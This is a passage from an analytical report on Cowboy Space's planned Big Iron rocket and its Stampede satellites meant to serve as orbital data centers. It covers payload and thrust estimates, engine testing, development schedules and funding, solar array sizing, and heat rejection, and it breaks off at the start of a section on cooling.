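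The companies reply that waiting is risky too. "We cannot get enough launches on time," Avellan said at the Blacklift event. Halliwell says that during a delay, a satellite company must keep paying its engineers but has nothing to sell until the satellite reaches orbit. For Cowboy Space, a long wait could also let SpaceX sign up the first large customers for orbital computing.

That is a good reason to secure a launch supply, but a weaker reason to build a first data center that only Big Iron can launch. A smaller satellite could test the computing business while the rocket was still in development, and Reason-2 should do some of this testing in 2027. If the launch shortage lasts into the 2030s, a working Big Iron could also find paying customers through Big Iron Express, even if few people wanted to rent processors in space.

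## How Big Iron is designed, and the target of a first flight in 2028

Big Iron would stand 86 meters tall, with a stainless steel body and nine Clydesdale engines on its first stage. Each engine would burn methane with liquid oxygen and produce 300,000 pounds of thrust. The first stage would land after each flight. Cowboy Space says the rocket will carry more than 15 metric tons to sun-synchronous orbit.

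The engineers relied on proven designs to move fast and keep costs down, Woodburn reports. In outline, the result resembles SpaceX's Falcon 9.

| | Big Iron (planned) | Falcon 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 86 meters | 70 meters |
| First-stage engines | 9 | 9 |
| Thrust per engine | 300,000 pounds | 190,000 pounds |
| Thrust at liftoff | 2.7 million pounds | 1.7 million pounds |
| Liftoff mass | About 940 tons (estimate) | 549 tons |
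| Fuel | Methane | Kerosene |
| Main material | Stainless steel | Aluminum-lithium alloy |
| Payload | More than 15 tons to sun-synchronous orbit | About 17.5 tons to an easier low orbit when the first stage lands at sea |
| Upper stage | Stays in orbit as a satellite | Thrown away |

The published specifications leave out Big Iron's weight, but the thrust gives a good idea of it. A rocket has to push harder than it weighs, and most large ones leave the pad with a thrust of 1.2 to 1.4 times their weight. Nine Clydesdales would produce 12.0 meganewtons. At a ratio of 1.3:

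liftoff mass = 12.0 million newtons ÷ (1.3 × 9.81 meters per second squared) ≈ 940 tons

A ratio of 1.2 would allow 1,020 tons. Falcon 9's ratio, 1.4, would give 875.

In May, PoweredByAI's *There aren't enough rockets for space data centers* inferred from the satellite's mass that the rocket would be "slightly more powerful" than Falcon 9. The October design has nearly 60 percent more thrust than Falcon 9, so either the estimate was too low or Cowboy Space enlarged the rocket after May.

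### Can it lift 15 tons?

The rocket equation can also test the payload claim. To reach a sun-synchronous orbit 700 kilometers up, the two stages together have to supply about 9.7 kilometers per second of velocity change. That is slightly more than the roughly 9.4 used earlier, because a rocket flying toward a pole gets no help from the Earth's rotation.

The rest of the inputs are assumptions. The favorable case has a light first stage that lands at sea. The cautious case has less efficient engines on both stages and a heavier first stage that keeps enough propellant to fly back to its launch site.

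| Assumption | Favorable case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Liftoff mass | 940 tons | 940 tons |
| First-stage exhaust speed, averaged over the climb | 3.2 km/s | 3.0 km/s |
| Empty first stage | 60 tons | 90 tons |
| Propellant kept for landing | 40 tons | 90 tons |
| Upper-stage propellant | 150 tons | 150 tons |
| Upper-stage exhaust speed | 3.6 km/s | 3.2 km/s |
| **Result: total mass reaching orbit** | **36 tons** | **21 tons** |

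In the favorable case, the rocket weighs 286 tons when the first-stage engines shut down: 60 tons of empty stage, 40 of landing propellant, 150 of upper-stage propellant and the 36 tons bound for orbit. The first burn adds 3.2 × ln(940 ÷ 286), or 3.8 kilometers per second. The first stage then drops away, and the upper stage burns down from 186 tons to 36, adding 3.6 × ln(186 ÷ 36), or 5.9 kilometers per second, for a total of 9.7. In the cautious case, the same steps give 3.0 for the first stage and 6.7 for the upper stage.

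Both results include the empty upper stage. If it weighs 7 tons, a plausible figure for a steel stage of this size, the rocket could carry 29 tons of payload in the favorable case and 14 in the cautious one. Cowboy Space's claim of more than 15 tons is believable, and even modest for a rocket with this much thrust. The company could miss several of its design targets and still come close to that payload.

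The upper stage's engine is the largest unknown. Its main fuel could be the ammonia on board, just as the X-15 rocket plane burned ammonia with liquid oxygen in the 1960s. Ammonia gives a slower exhaust than methane, so the cautious case uses an exhaust speed of 3.2 kilometers per second. Using that speed in the favorable case, with nothing else changed, would cut the mass in orbit from 36 tons to 29. If the ammonia is only for small steering thrusters and the main engine burns methane, the loss would be much smaller.

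### What the 15 tons includes

In May, PoweredByAI and Data Center Frontier reported 20 to 25 tons as the mass of each satellite, but SpaceNews and *Startup Cowboy is developing a rocket with upper stages*, published on a Ukrainian government site, reported it as the rocket's payload capacity. It is unclear whether the October figure of 15 tons or more includes the stage.

On an ordinary rocket, the payload is whatever separates from the upper stage. Nothing separates from Big Iron's upper stage, so it is unclear what counts as payload. The same ambiguity applies to Explorer 1, the first US satellite. PoweredByAI points out that the satellite was the final stage of its rocket, with a radio and a few instruments inside. Its usual published mass of 14 kilograms includes the burned-out motor, and the instruments made up only about 8 kilograms of that.

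The two figures agree if the 15 tons excludes the empty stage. Cowboy Space's offer of flights to outside customers supports that reading, since those customers would expect the figure to cover only their own payload.

If the 15 tons is instead the weight of everything in orbit, the satellite has lost at least a quarter of its planned mass since May. The rocket would also put 6 tons less into orbit than in the cautious case. The data center would be very hard to build, because the stage would take up 7 tons and leave only 8 for a megawatt of solar panels, computers and everything else. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one before Vera Rubin, weighs about 1.4 tons on the ground, so five racks of that weight would use up 7 of the 8 tons.

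A change of orbit could also explain part of the difference. If the range in May was a payload capacity, it may have been for a low orbit that is easier to reach than sun-synchronous orbit. Launching east into such an orbit takes roughly half a kilometer per second less speed, which would let the rocket in the two cases above carry 3.5 to 6 tons more. A rocket that can take 15 tons to sun-synchronous orbit could then take 18.5 to 21 tons to the easier orbit, close to the bottom of the May range.

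The sources do not settle the question, but the calculation and the commercial offer both suggest 15 tons of equipment on top of the stage, for a total satellite mass of 20 tons or more. Cowboy Space could clear this up by publishing the mass of the whole satellite on arrival in orbit.

### What each design choice costs in mass

Adding mass to the upper stage reduces the payload far more than adding it to the first stage. The upper stage goes all the way to orbit, so each extra ton means a ton less payload. The first stage falls away early in the climb, so in the two cases above, an extra ton there reduces the payload by only 60 to 120 kilograms.

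Stainless steel is cheap and easy to weld, becomes stronger at the temperature of liquid oxygen, and withstands the heat of a returning first stage better than aluminum does. SpaceX chose it for Starship for these reasons. But it is nearly three times as dense as aluminum. If Big Iron is 4.5 meters wide, each extra millimeter of steel in the walls of the first-stage tanks would add 5.8 tons to the rocket and reduce its payload by 350 to 700 kilograms. An extra millimeter in the upper stage's tanks would reduce the payload by 1.3 tons, even though those tanks are much smaller. Cowboy Space would recover some of that loss by using the upper stage's skin as a radiator.

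Methane burns cleaner than kerosene, which leaves soot that workers may have to clean out of an engine between flights. Methane therefore suits an engine that has to fly often, and it gives a somewhat faster exhaust. But it is much less dense, so a given weight of methane and oxygen needs about 20 percent more tank space than the same weight of kerosene and oxygen, and the bigger tanks weigh more.

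Nexithon Technologies writes that Cowboy Space sized Big Iron to fit the width of a road, so that workers can build it in one place and ship it to another. Wider rockets have to travel by barge or be built near the pad. Being able to use roads matters a good deal to Cowboy Space because the factory building it has leased is in a suburb of Seattle, far from any orbital launch site in regular use.

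The rocket would still be awkward to move by road. About 840 tons of methane and oxygen would fill 1,000 cubic meters. In a rocket as narrow as Falcon 9, which is 3.7 meters wide, the tanks alone would be 93 meters long, longer than all of Big Iron. If the engines, the payload and the gaps between tanks take up 20 meters of its height, Big Iron has to be at least 4.4 meters wide. A US interstate lane is 3.7 meters wide, so a stage would take up more than a lane, and the driver would have to avoid low bridges. Big Iron would also be about as slender as Falcon 9, which is sensitive to strong winds high in the atmosphere. Stiffening the walls against bending or making them thicker would add weight.

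Reserving propellant to land the first stage reduces Big Iron's payload more than any other deliberate design choice. If the stage burned all of that propellant on the way up, the rocket could put 6 more tons in orbit in the favorable case and 7 in the cautious one. In exchange, the company keeps nine engines and most of the rocket's structure, which a business that depends on thousands of launches could hardly afford to throw away each time.

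The first few flights might not land the booster. Bhatt said in May that he expected it to be reusable "eventually," according to PoweredByAI. If an early Big Iron turned out too heavy, Cowboy Space could give up the landing and use the extra 6 or 7 tons of capacity to get a complete satellite into orbit. SpaceX also flew Falcon 9 for five and a half years before it landed a first stage.

Big Iron has nine engines. A single engine producing the same 12 meganewtons of thrust would be larger than any liquid-fueled engine ever flown. Nine smaller ones are easier to test, and the factory gets more practice at building them. If one failed just after liftoff, the other eight would still produce thrust equal to 1.16 times the rocket's weight, enough for it to keep climbing.

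Landing also requires small engines. A nearly empty first stage would weigh 60 to 90 tons. One Clydesdale at full power would produce thrust of 1.5 to 2.3 times that weight, which is about right for slowing down. All nine would produce 14 to 20 times the weight and send the stage back up. But using nine engines requires extra plumbing, and nine sets of pumps and valves all have to work.

### What the engine test in October covered

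Cowboy Space tested Clydesdale's combustion chamber at NASA's Stennis Space Center in the week before the unveiling. About 30 people worked on the chamber for 90 days, or seven or eight person-years in total, which is very little for a component of this size. The published accounts don't give the test's duration, pressure or thrust, so it is hard to say how close the chamber came to flight conditions.

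A complete engine has to push propellant into the combustion chamber against the pressure of the gas burning there. At Stennis, high-pressure propellant tanks next to the test stands can do this for a visiting company, so it can learn whether its chamber burns steadily and stays cool before it has a working pump. NASA describes those tanks as a main reason why Launcher, an earlier rocket startup, brought its own combustion chamber to the center.

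The rocket's tanks have to be light, so they can hold only a low pressure, and turbopumps have to raise the propellant to the pressure the engines need. Each Clydesdale would burn about 445 kilograms of propellant a second. If its pumps raise the pressure to 150 times that of the atmosphere and are 70 percent efficient, they need about 11 megawatts, as much as eleven Stampede satellites would generate. A small turbine has to supply that power, with very hot gas on one side and propellant at about minus 180 degrees Celsius close by. Starting it is also delicate, because the valves have to open in the right order within fractions of a second.

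A successful chamber test does not guarantee that a rocket will fly. Launcher fired its chamber at full thrust at Stennis in 2022, but the space station company Vast bought Launcher the next year and canceled the rocket.

The next big step is the full-mission firing that Yaffe scheduled for the summer of 2027. At the rate above, the first stage would use up its propellant for the climb in about 160 seconds, so the test would have to last about that long, and should include the restarts that a landing requires.

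One such firing would be a milestone, but engineers need many more before they can trust an engine. ExecutiveGov's *Future SLS Rocket Engine Undergoes Hot Fire Testing at Stennis Space Center* describes a series of 12 tests just to certify new ways of manufacturing the RS-25, which had already flown for decades on the Space Shuttle. In one test, the engine ran at slightly more than flight power for 650 seconds, though a flight needs only 500. Cowboy Space may accept more risk than NASA does, since no one will be on board, but it will still have to find out how its engines wear and how much they differ from one another.

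The next task is to fire nine engines together on a complete stage, where they share tanks and shake one another. Problems can appear even if each engine works well alone. In January 2021, NASA and Boeing fired the core stage of the Space Launch System, a rocket for sending astronauts to the Moon. The test was supposed to last eight minutes but ended after 67.7 seconds, according to *NASA SLS Core Stage aborts high-stakes Green Run static fire* (Sloss, 2021). A second test two months later ran to the end, and the rocket first flew 20 months after that.

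Big Iron also needs a launch pad. In June, Yaffe said the goals for the following twelve months included securing a pad, starting construction, and beginning work on test and production facilities. A pad for a rocket of this size needs large propellant tanks, a system that sprays water to absorb noise and heat, and a structure to hold the rocket down while the engines start. Even if construction starts in mid-2027, the builders will have about 18 months before the end of 2028.

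### How long other rockets took

Cowboy Space announced its rocket in May 2026 and hopes to launch it 2.6 years later, in late 2028. The table compares that interval with those for other rockets, counting from the public announcement or, for Terran 1 and Nova, from the founding of the company. Some companies started work before they announced anything, so several of the times understate how long development took.

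| Rocket | Start | First launch | Time | Result of first launch | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | September 2005 | June 2010 | 4.7 years | Reached orbit | About $300 million to develop |
| Electron (Rocket Lab) | July 2014 | May 2017 | 2.8 years | Failed | About $100 million to develop |
| Vulcan (ULA) | April 2015 | January 2024 | 8.7 years | Reached orbit | — |
| Terran 1 (Relativity) | 2015 | March 2023 | About 7 years | Failed | More than $1.3 billion raised by the company |
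| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | September 2016 | January 2025 | 8.3 years | Reached orbit, first stage lost | $2.5 billion, as Jeff Bezos put it in 2017 |
| Nova (Stoke) | 2019 | Planned for early 2027 | More than 7 years | — | $1 billion in its latest round alone (Dinner) |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace) | November 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years | Reached orbit, first stage crashed | — |
| **Big Iron (Cowboy Space)** | **May 2026** | **Planned for late 2028** | **2.6 years** | — | **$365 million raised for the whole company** |

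Two of these rockets reached their first flight about as quickly as Big Iron is supposed to. Electron weighs about 12.5 tons at liftoff, roughly one seventy-fifth of the estimate for Big Iron, and its engines use electric pumps, which are much simpler than turbopumps.

Zhuque-3, a Chinese rocket, is a better precedent. It is also stainless steel, burns methane in nine first-stage engines, and has a first stage that is meant to land. LandSpace got it into orbit two years after presenting it, but the company had already reached orbit with a smaller methane rocket that used an earlier version of the same engine. Zhuque-3 reached orbit more than six years after LandSpace first fired that earlier version in 2019. Cowboy Space has no earlier rocket and wants to launch about a year and a half after it has a complete engine. Blue Origin's BE-4 methane engine first flew, on Vulcan, more than six years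 after its first firing.

The table also makes the industry look more successful than it is, because it leaves out most of the companies that never reached the pad. About 150 rocket startups existed when Stoke's founders were making their plans, according to Contrary Research's *Stoke Space*. Quartz's *Phantom Space snaps up Astra's Chris Thompson in rocket race* reported that dozens of companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on small rockets, but only two, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit, had put satellites in orbit. Virgin Orbit later went bankrupt. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) reports that launch failures, delays and lack of money have continued to push companies out. One was ABL Space, which lost two rockets and abandoned the business. Its former launch site at Cape Canaveral is next to Stoke's, according to *Stoke Space goes for broke to solve the only launch problem*.

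Established organizations miss dates as well. In January 2026, an Ars Technica reporter listed 20 launches and landings officially due that year. Only one had taken place by early July, according to the site's *Rocket Report* (2026), and many of the others had moved to 2027.

### Whether the money is enough

Falcon 9 is the most encouraging example for a company with a small budget. SpaceX developed it for about $300 million, after spending some $90 million on Falcon 1, the small rocket its engine came from. Together, the two would cost nearly $600 million in today's dollars. The resulting rocket had less than half of Big Iron's planned thrust, and its first stage could not land.

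Cowboy Space has raised $365 million in total, and it has to develop a satellite unlike any that exists as well as the rocket. Even if it had spent none of the money by the time of the unveiling, it would have about $14 million a month until the end of 2028. That could pay for a few hundred engineers, but hardly for a factory, test stands and a launch pad as well. The company will almost certainly need to raise more before the first flight. A good time to ask would be after a successful engine firing in 2027. If the firing slips, the company will need more money and investors will have less reason to provide it.

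### How firm the date is

Yaffe's statement that Cowboy Space is "almost a year ahead of schedule" is hard to check because the company has not published that schedule. The planned launch date has not moved earlier. In May, Bhatt told Payload that the rocket would fly no earlier than the end of 2028. In October, Aviation Week's *Cowboy Space Details 'Big Iron' Launcher Plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to launch before the end of 2028. Both can be true only if the rocket flies in the last weeks of that year, which leaves no room for delay. The lead may apply only to the combustion chamber, or the company may be keeping the extra time in reserve. If the lead is real, a complete engine should be firing well before the summer of 2027.

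The company deserves some credit for launching Reason-1 in the year it had promised, though an experienced manufacturer supplied the bus and Reason-1 flew on someone else's rocket.

Its leaders have been fairly open about the risk. Bhatt conceded at the unveiling that a lot has to go right, as Nexithon Technologies paraphrases him, and Yaffe told Woodburn that "we just still have a lot of executing to do." The small print of the June slides describes rocket development as "an inherently high-risk endeavor" and lists engine testing, stage qualification and the launch site as areas where delays could do serious harm. Those are the three pieces of work that remain between the October test and a launch.

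A first flight in late 2028 is possible but unlikely. If Big Iron took as long as Falcon 9 did, it would fly in early 2031, a delay within the two to four years that Quilty Space found typical of established rocket makers. A launch in 2029 would be an excellent result for a company that began with about 45 people.

The first launch may not deliver a data center either, although Bhatt told SpaceNews in May that the first rocket would carry a one-megawatt data center. New rockets often fail on their first flight, as Electron and Terran 1 did, so companies commonly launch something cheap. SpaceX put a mock-up of its Dragon capsule on the first Falcon 9. If Cowboy Space loaded hundreds of GPUs onto the first Big Iron, it would risk expensive processors on an untested rocket. If it flew the upper stage with dummy weights instead, it could still test the solar wings and the cooling system, but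 customers would have to wait for the second flight.

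## How the upper stage becomes a solar-powered satellite

Big Iron's upper stage will reach orbit as a nearly empty rocket with folded solar wings and idle computers. Controllers will have to turn it into a working satellite remotely, with nobody there to free a stuck part. Cowboy Space has named the main steps but hasn't published a detailed procedure. The order is still fairly clear, because the engine has to finish firing before the fragile wings open, and the processors can't run until they have power and cooling.

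### Engine cutoff and leftover propellant

An upper stage usually burns its engine twice to reach a circular orbit at 700 kilometers. The first burn puts it on an oval path whose altitude ranges from about 200 to 700 kilometers. The stage then coasts for about 47 minutes to the highest point, where a second burn adds the last 140 meters per second of speed.

If the engine failed to restart, Cowboy Space would lose the data center. The low point of the orbit would stay at 200 kilometers, where the air is thick enough to bring the stage down within months. The satellite could survive a smaller error. Each meter per second that the burn fell short would leave the low point almost 4 kilometers too low, so a shortfall of 20 meters per second would put it at about 625 kilometers. Small thrusters could make up the difference with roughly 250 kilograms of propellant. An error of a tenth of a degree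 in the orbit's tilt would turn the orbit away from the line between day and night by about 4 degrees a year.

Ordinary satellites run the same risks, as New Glenn's stranding of BlueBird 7 showed. But they then separate from the stage, whereas Cowboy Space has to make the stage safe to keep for years.

If 1 percent of the upper stage's propellant remained after the last burn, the tanks would still hold about 1.5 tons. Sunlight would warm the tanks and boil the liquid, and the pressure would rise until a valve released the gas or a tank burst. In 1986 the upper stage of a European Ariane 1 exploded nine months after launch, at an altitude of about 800 kilometers, and left nearly 500 pieces large enough to track. Operators now try to passivate a stage once it has delivered its satellite, which means venting the propellant, releasing the pressurized gas and draining the batteries.

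Cowboy Space can do only part of this, because the satellite needs nitrogen to open its wings, ammonia for cooling, and batteries. Ammonia needs about ten times atmospheric pressure to stay liquid at 25 degrees Celsius and about twenty times at 50 degrees, so the satellite would contain pressurized tanks or pipes for its whole working life.

Uneven venting would set the stage spinning, though its thrusters could probably stop the spin. A vent stuck shut could burst a tank, destroying the satellite and scattering debris through the orbits meant for thousands of others. Backup valves reduce that risk. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, objected that Cowboy Space's application makes only general promises to limit debris and includes no quantified assessment.

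### Opening the wings with nitrogen

A rocket needs gas in its tanks to fill the space the propellant leaves, or the pressure would fall and the pumps would run dry. Big Iron's upper stage uses nitrogen, which would then also open the wings. The company has not explained how, but the gas could inflate long tubes or extend telescoping masts.

Either way, the wings would need little gas. If four tubes carried them, each 60 meters long and 30 centimeters wide, the tubes would hold 17 cubic meters in total. Filling them to half of atmospheric pressure would take about 10 kilograms of nitrogen, and the gas would push on the end of each tube with a force equal to the weight of 360 kilograms on Earth. A motor and a folding metal mast strong enough for the same job would weigh far more.

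Controlling how the wings unfold is harder than supplying the force to unfold them. In 1996 NASA released a 14-meter antenna from the Space Shuttle and inflated it on three 28-meter struts. The struts reached their full length, but the structure moved unpredictably as it inflated. Large solar panels that moved this way could tangle or tear. Inflated tubes also leak eventually, so the wings need latches or stiffeners that hold them open without pressure.

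If neither wing opened, the batteries would run out within hours and the satellite would stop working. If only one opened, the satellite could run about two of its five racks, but its lopsided shape would make it harder to steer. A tear might disable only part of a wing, but Stampede satellites would have no crew to repair it. When astronauts on the International Space Station reopened a folded wing in 2007, a guide wire snagged and tore it, and one of them had to go outside to stitch it together.

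Ground tests can reduce these risks, but the first test of the complete deployment would take place in orbit. The world's largest vacuum chamber for spacecraft, at a NASA site in Ohio, is 30 meters wide and 37 meters high, too small for a 60-meter wing. Engineers can test sections in vacuum and hang a full wing from cables to offset gravity. In June, Yaffe said the company was still designing the equipment for deploying the panels.

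Once the wings are open, the acceleration from firing the main engine again would probably break them. Small thrusters would therefore have to make every later change of orbit, including the final descent.

### Facing the Sun and starting the computers

The thrusters then turn the satellite toward the Sun. This doesn't require great accuracy, because panels pointing 10 degrees away from the Sun lose only 1.5 percent of their power, and panels pointing 60 degrees away still produce half. The satellite could survive a failed first attempt as long as its batteries lasted until controllers stopped any tumbling.

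Once the satellite has power, pumps can start moving ammonia between the computers and the rocket's skin. Nitrogen dissolved in the ammonia may form bubbles, which can stop a pump. A spare pump would take over if one broke down, and valves could isolate a small leak. If the whole loop failed, the satellite could still communicate with the ground and hold its position, but it could run only a small fraction of its processors.

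Controllers would probably switch on the racks one at a time. Each rack uses roughly 200 kilowatts, and losing one would still leave 80 percent of the computing. The June slides list the checks that a data center on the ground goes through before opening, including full-load runs, leak detection and sudden changes in power. Cowboy Space can do versions of all three before launch. In orbit, no technician can replace a failed part, so controllers would have to switch to a spare or do without.

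### How large the solar array has to be

Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter. If 20 percent of that becomes usable electricity:

area = 1,000,000 watts ÷ (1,361 × 0.20) ≈ 3,700 square meters

That is about half a soccer field. The 20 percent is an assumption about the whole system. The best cells in common use on satellites are expensive and convert about 30 percent of sunlight, while good silicon cells convert about 22 percent. Gaps between cells, heat, wiring and radiation damage could cut both figures by a third, to 20 percent for the expensive cells and about 15 percent for silicon. Using silicon would then raise the area to 4,900 square meters, and adding 10 percent for pumps, lasers and other equipment would make it 5,400.

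Cowboy Space's published dimensions are consistent with either type. According to Nexithon Technologies, the FCC asked Cowboy Space on 28 August for details including the satellite's size, and in October the company gave it as 132 by 73 meters. A rectangle that size covers about 9,600 square meters. The June slides show 60-meter wings. Two of them end to end would leave 12 meters of the 132-meter length for the stage and its mounts.

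Each wing would then need to be 31 meters wide for the expensive cells, or 45 meters for silicon with the extra allowance. Wings that filled all 73 meters would produce about 2.4 megawatts at 20 percent efficiency, far more than the satellite needs. More likely, the wings are narrower and something else, perhaps unfolding radiators, accounts for the rest of the width. The June slides label the radiators separately from the wings.

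No one has opened an array this powerful in orbit.

| Spacecraft | Size | Solar power in full sunlight | How the array reached orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViaSat-3, a large communications satellite | 44 meters across | More than 30 kilowatts | One launch, no crew |
| One pair of the space station's original wings | 73 meters across | About 60 kilowatts | One Space Shuttle flight, with a crew |
| All eight original station wings | Whole station: 109 by 73 meters | About 240 kilowatts | Four Shuttle flights, 2000 to 2009 |
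| **Stampede satellite (planned)** | **132 by 73 meters** | **At least 1,000 kilowatts** | **One launch, no crew** |

The station's average of 100 kilowatts is lower than its output in sunlight because the station spends about a third of most orbits in shadow. In sunlight, a Stampede satellite would have to produce about four times as much power as the station's eight original wings combined, and about 30 times as much as ViaSat-3.

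Weight may be a bigger obstacle than area. The roll-out arrays that astronauts began adding to the station in 2021 produce more than 20 kilowatts each and weigh about 340 kilograms. Fifty of them would supply a megawatt but weigh 17 tons, more than the 15 tons of equipment that Big Iron may be able to carry. If the racks take up 7 tons, 8 tons remain for the wings, batteries, lasers and everything else. Wings weighing 5 tons would have to produce 200 watts per kilogram to supply a megawatt. That is more than three times the output of the station's roll-out arrays per kilogram, and small fan-shaped wings have reached only about 150 watts per kilogram.

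The choice of solar cell affects both weight and price. The efficient cells on many satellites often cost around $100 a watt, or $100 million for one Stampede satellite. Silicon cells would cost far less but need a larger wing. Yaffe said in June that the company was finalizing its choice of cells. It had also signed a research agreement on new manufacturing methods with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

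The company's machinery can make more than 10 megawatts of solar cells. If that is a yearly figure, the company could equip about ten satellites a year, which is plenty for the first flights. But making cells for all 20,000 satellites at that rate would take about 2,000 years, so Stampede would need either a much larger factory or an outside supplier.

The benefit is that the panel works nearly all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) calls the cost of energy the main case for orbital data centers, since panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on Earth. A square meter of panel facing the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit receives about 11,600 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, while the same panel in a sunny desert receives around 2,500.

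### Eclipses, drag and pointing

Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026) quotes the company's promise of "continuous" solar energy in its application. The June slides use "near-continuous," which is more accurate because of the eclipse season around one solstice.

At 700 kilometers, the longest eclipses would last 19 minutes, and keeping a one-megawatt load running through one would require 317 kilowatt-hours. Batteries for that would weigh about 2 tons, and recharging them before the next eclipse would take nearly a quarter more solar power. If the satellite paused its processors during every eclipse, it would lose only about 3 percent of its computing time over the year. Pausing looks like the better choice if customers can accept the interruptions. The satellite would still need smaller batteries for its radios, pumps and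 heaters. Its wings would also cool by well over 100 degrees Celsius in a few minutes and heat up again just as fast, which can bend them and wear out their joints.

For the rest of the year, the dawn-dusk orbit makes pointing easier. Sunlight comes from the side of the satellite's path, so wings that face the Sun also travel edge-on through the thin air at that height. With 3,700 square meters of panel facing forward, a 25-ton satellite at 700 kilometers would sink about 20 kilometers a year in average conditions. With the panels edge-on, it would sink about half a kilometer a year, which small thrusters could easily correct. Drag can be several times stronger when the Sun is active, because the upper atmosphere swells, but drag is much weaker at 1,000 kilometers than at 700.

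The arrangement works less well in the eclipse season, when the Sun is up to 32 degrees away from directly facing the panels. If the wings stayed edge-on to the air, they would lose up to 15 percent of their power, which an array with some margin could absorb. Tilting them toward the Sun would recover the power but increase the drag. It would also twist the satellite, because gravity pulls slightly harder on whichever wing is closer to the Earth. With 5 tons of wings spread over 132 meters, the torque could reach about 12 newton-meters. That is more than ten times what the spinning wheels on a typical satellite can counter, so Cowboy Space would need heavy gyroscopes like the space station's.

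### What the shared structure saves and what it costs

A shared design would eliminate the separate satellite bus, which has a shell, flight computer, radios, batteries and steering thrusters. On a normal launch, the upper stage carries its own computer, radios, batteries and thrusters as well. In its May announcement, Cowboy Space called this duplication "redundant mass." SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company also expects the shared design to lower its hardware costs.

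In the two payload cases for Big Iron, the rocket weighs 26 to 45 tons at liftoff for each ton that reaches orbit. Saving the 3 tons estimated earlier for the bus, adapter and radiators would therefore reduce the rocket and propellant needed by roughly 80 to 135 tons.

In exchange, Cowboy Space gives up any chance of flying the upper stage again. The satellite also has to carry the dead engine every time it changes orbit, and any parts it shares with the rocket stage have to meet the requirements of both. A flight computer or valve on an ordinary upper stage needs to work for only a few hours, but one that a Stampede satellite kept using would have to last for years in heat, cold and radiation. If that made the parts heavier, it would reduce the saving.

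The computers would also have a rougher ride. If the upper stage used one engine with the thrust of a Clydesdale, acceleration just before cutoff would reach 4 to 6.5 times normal gravity, unless the engine throttled down. A 1.4-ton rack would press on its mounts like a weight of 5 to 9 tons. Ordinary satellites withstand similar acceleration, but they usually ride on an adapter that engineers can fit with vibration dampers. Cowboy Space would have to protect racks full of cables, connectors and coolant hoses inside the stage itself, near an engine and tanks of very cold liquid.

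The shared design also complicates testing. A rocket company can usually test-fire a new stage before attaching an expensive satellite. Cowboy Space would have to either fire the finished stage with the GPUs inside, which shakes them an extra time, or install them afterward, which means opening up and reworking a stage that has already passed its test.

Building the computers into the upper stage adds a risk after it reaches orbit, when a leaking valve or a burst tank could still end the mission. An ordinary satellite has already moved away from its stage by then. The design doesn't add the risk of a launch failure, which would destroy an ordinary satellite too.

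Each failure would also remove a full megawatt. Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies* contrasts the plan with that of Orbital, which proposes separate 100-kilowatt satellites launched on other companies' rockets. Ten of those would match the power of one Stampede satellite, and a fault in one would leave the other nine working. But ten satellites need ten sets of radios, thrusters and controls, and a launch failure could still destroy several at once.

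### Earlier stages that became satellites

Engineers have kept rocket stages working in orbit since the early space age. The most ambitious attempt was NASA's early design for Skylab, its first space station. A Saturn rocket's upper stage would burn its propellant on the way to orbit, and astronauts would then turn the empty hydrogen tank into living quarters. NASA could install little equipment in the tank before launch, because it would have to sit in liquid hydrogen at minus 253 degrees Celsius.

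NASA dropped the idea in 1969, when a larger Saturn V became available and could lift Skylab, a station that workers had already fitted out on the ground. Big Iron avoids much of the difficulty if its computers travel outside the propellant tanks. Skylab also showed that solar wings can be damaged during launch. A shield tore loose as the station launched in 1973, and as a result the station lost one of its two main wings and the other was jammed until astronauts cut it free.

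Agena, an American upper stage first launched in 1959, kept working after it reached orbit. It stayed attached to Corona spy satellites and held them steady while their cameras photographed the ground. In 1966, astronauts on two Gemini missions docked with Agenas and used the Agenas' engines to climb to higher orbits. These flights showed that an upper stage could restart its engine and control a spacecraft for days or longer.

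The closest match to Big Iron's planned satellite was Seasat, an ocean-observing mission that NASA launched in 1978. Its Agena upper stage stayed attached and powered the instruments from solar panels. A short circuit ended the mission after 105 days, and investigators traced it to the rotating contacts that carried electricity from the panels into the Agena. Stampede satellites would carry hundreds of times as much power, but in a dawn-dusk orbit the whole satellite can face the Sun, so its solar panels may not need rotating contacts.

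In 2020, Rocket Lab used the small top stage of its Electron rocket to release a customer's satellite, then commanded the stage itself to switch to satellite mode. The company called this first version of its Photon spacecraft First Light. Since 2022, India's space agency has also run experiments in orbit on spent fourth stages of its PSLV rocket that were fitted with solar panels.

Photon and the Indian stages are good evidence that a stage can perform a second mission after delivering a payload. They are weaker evidence for Big Iron, because they burn propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures and don't have to unfold wings 60 meters long.

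## How a megawatt of heat would be removed

A satellite that runs on a megawatt of electricity has to get rid of about a megawatt of heat. If the cooling stopped at full load, a 20-ton satellite would warm an average of about 6 degrees Celsius a minute. The chips would heat up much faster and would have to shut themselves down before controllers on the ground could react.

### Why cold space is a poor coolant

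A satellite is surrounded by a near-vacuum, which insulates it like the gap between the walls of a vacuum flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, the satellite has to release all its heat as infrared light, apart from the small amount of energy that leaves in its laser beams.

Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) reports that cooling is much harder in space than many people assume. This is closer to the truth than many descriptions of orbital data centers, which suggest that cooling is easy. For example, Forrester (2026), in *Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede*, wrote that the satellites would "tap the freezing cold of space." NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a policy paper from the University of Virginia, lists cooling among the constraints that the vacuum of orbit removes.

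The cold of deep space helps a little because, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, space sends almost no heat back to a radiator that faces it. But how fast the radiator sheds heat depends on its own temperature and area.

Estimates of the electricity saved by moving to orbit also vary widely. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) puts cooling at about 58 percent of the energy that data centers on the ground use. Forethought gives 7 to 10 percent for Google and Meta, which are among the most efficient operators, so a company competing with them could save much less.

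### From the chip to the radiator

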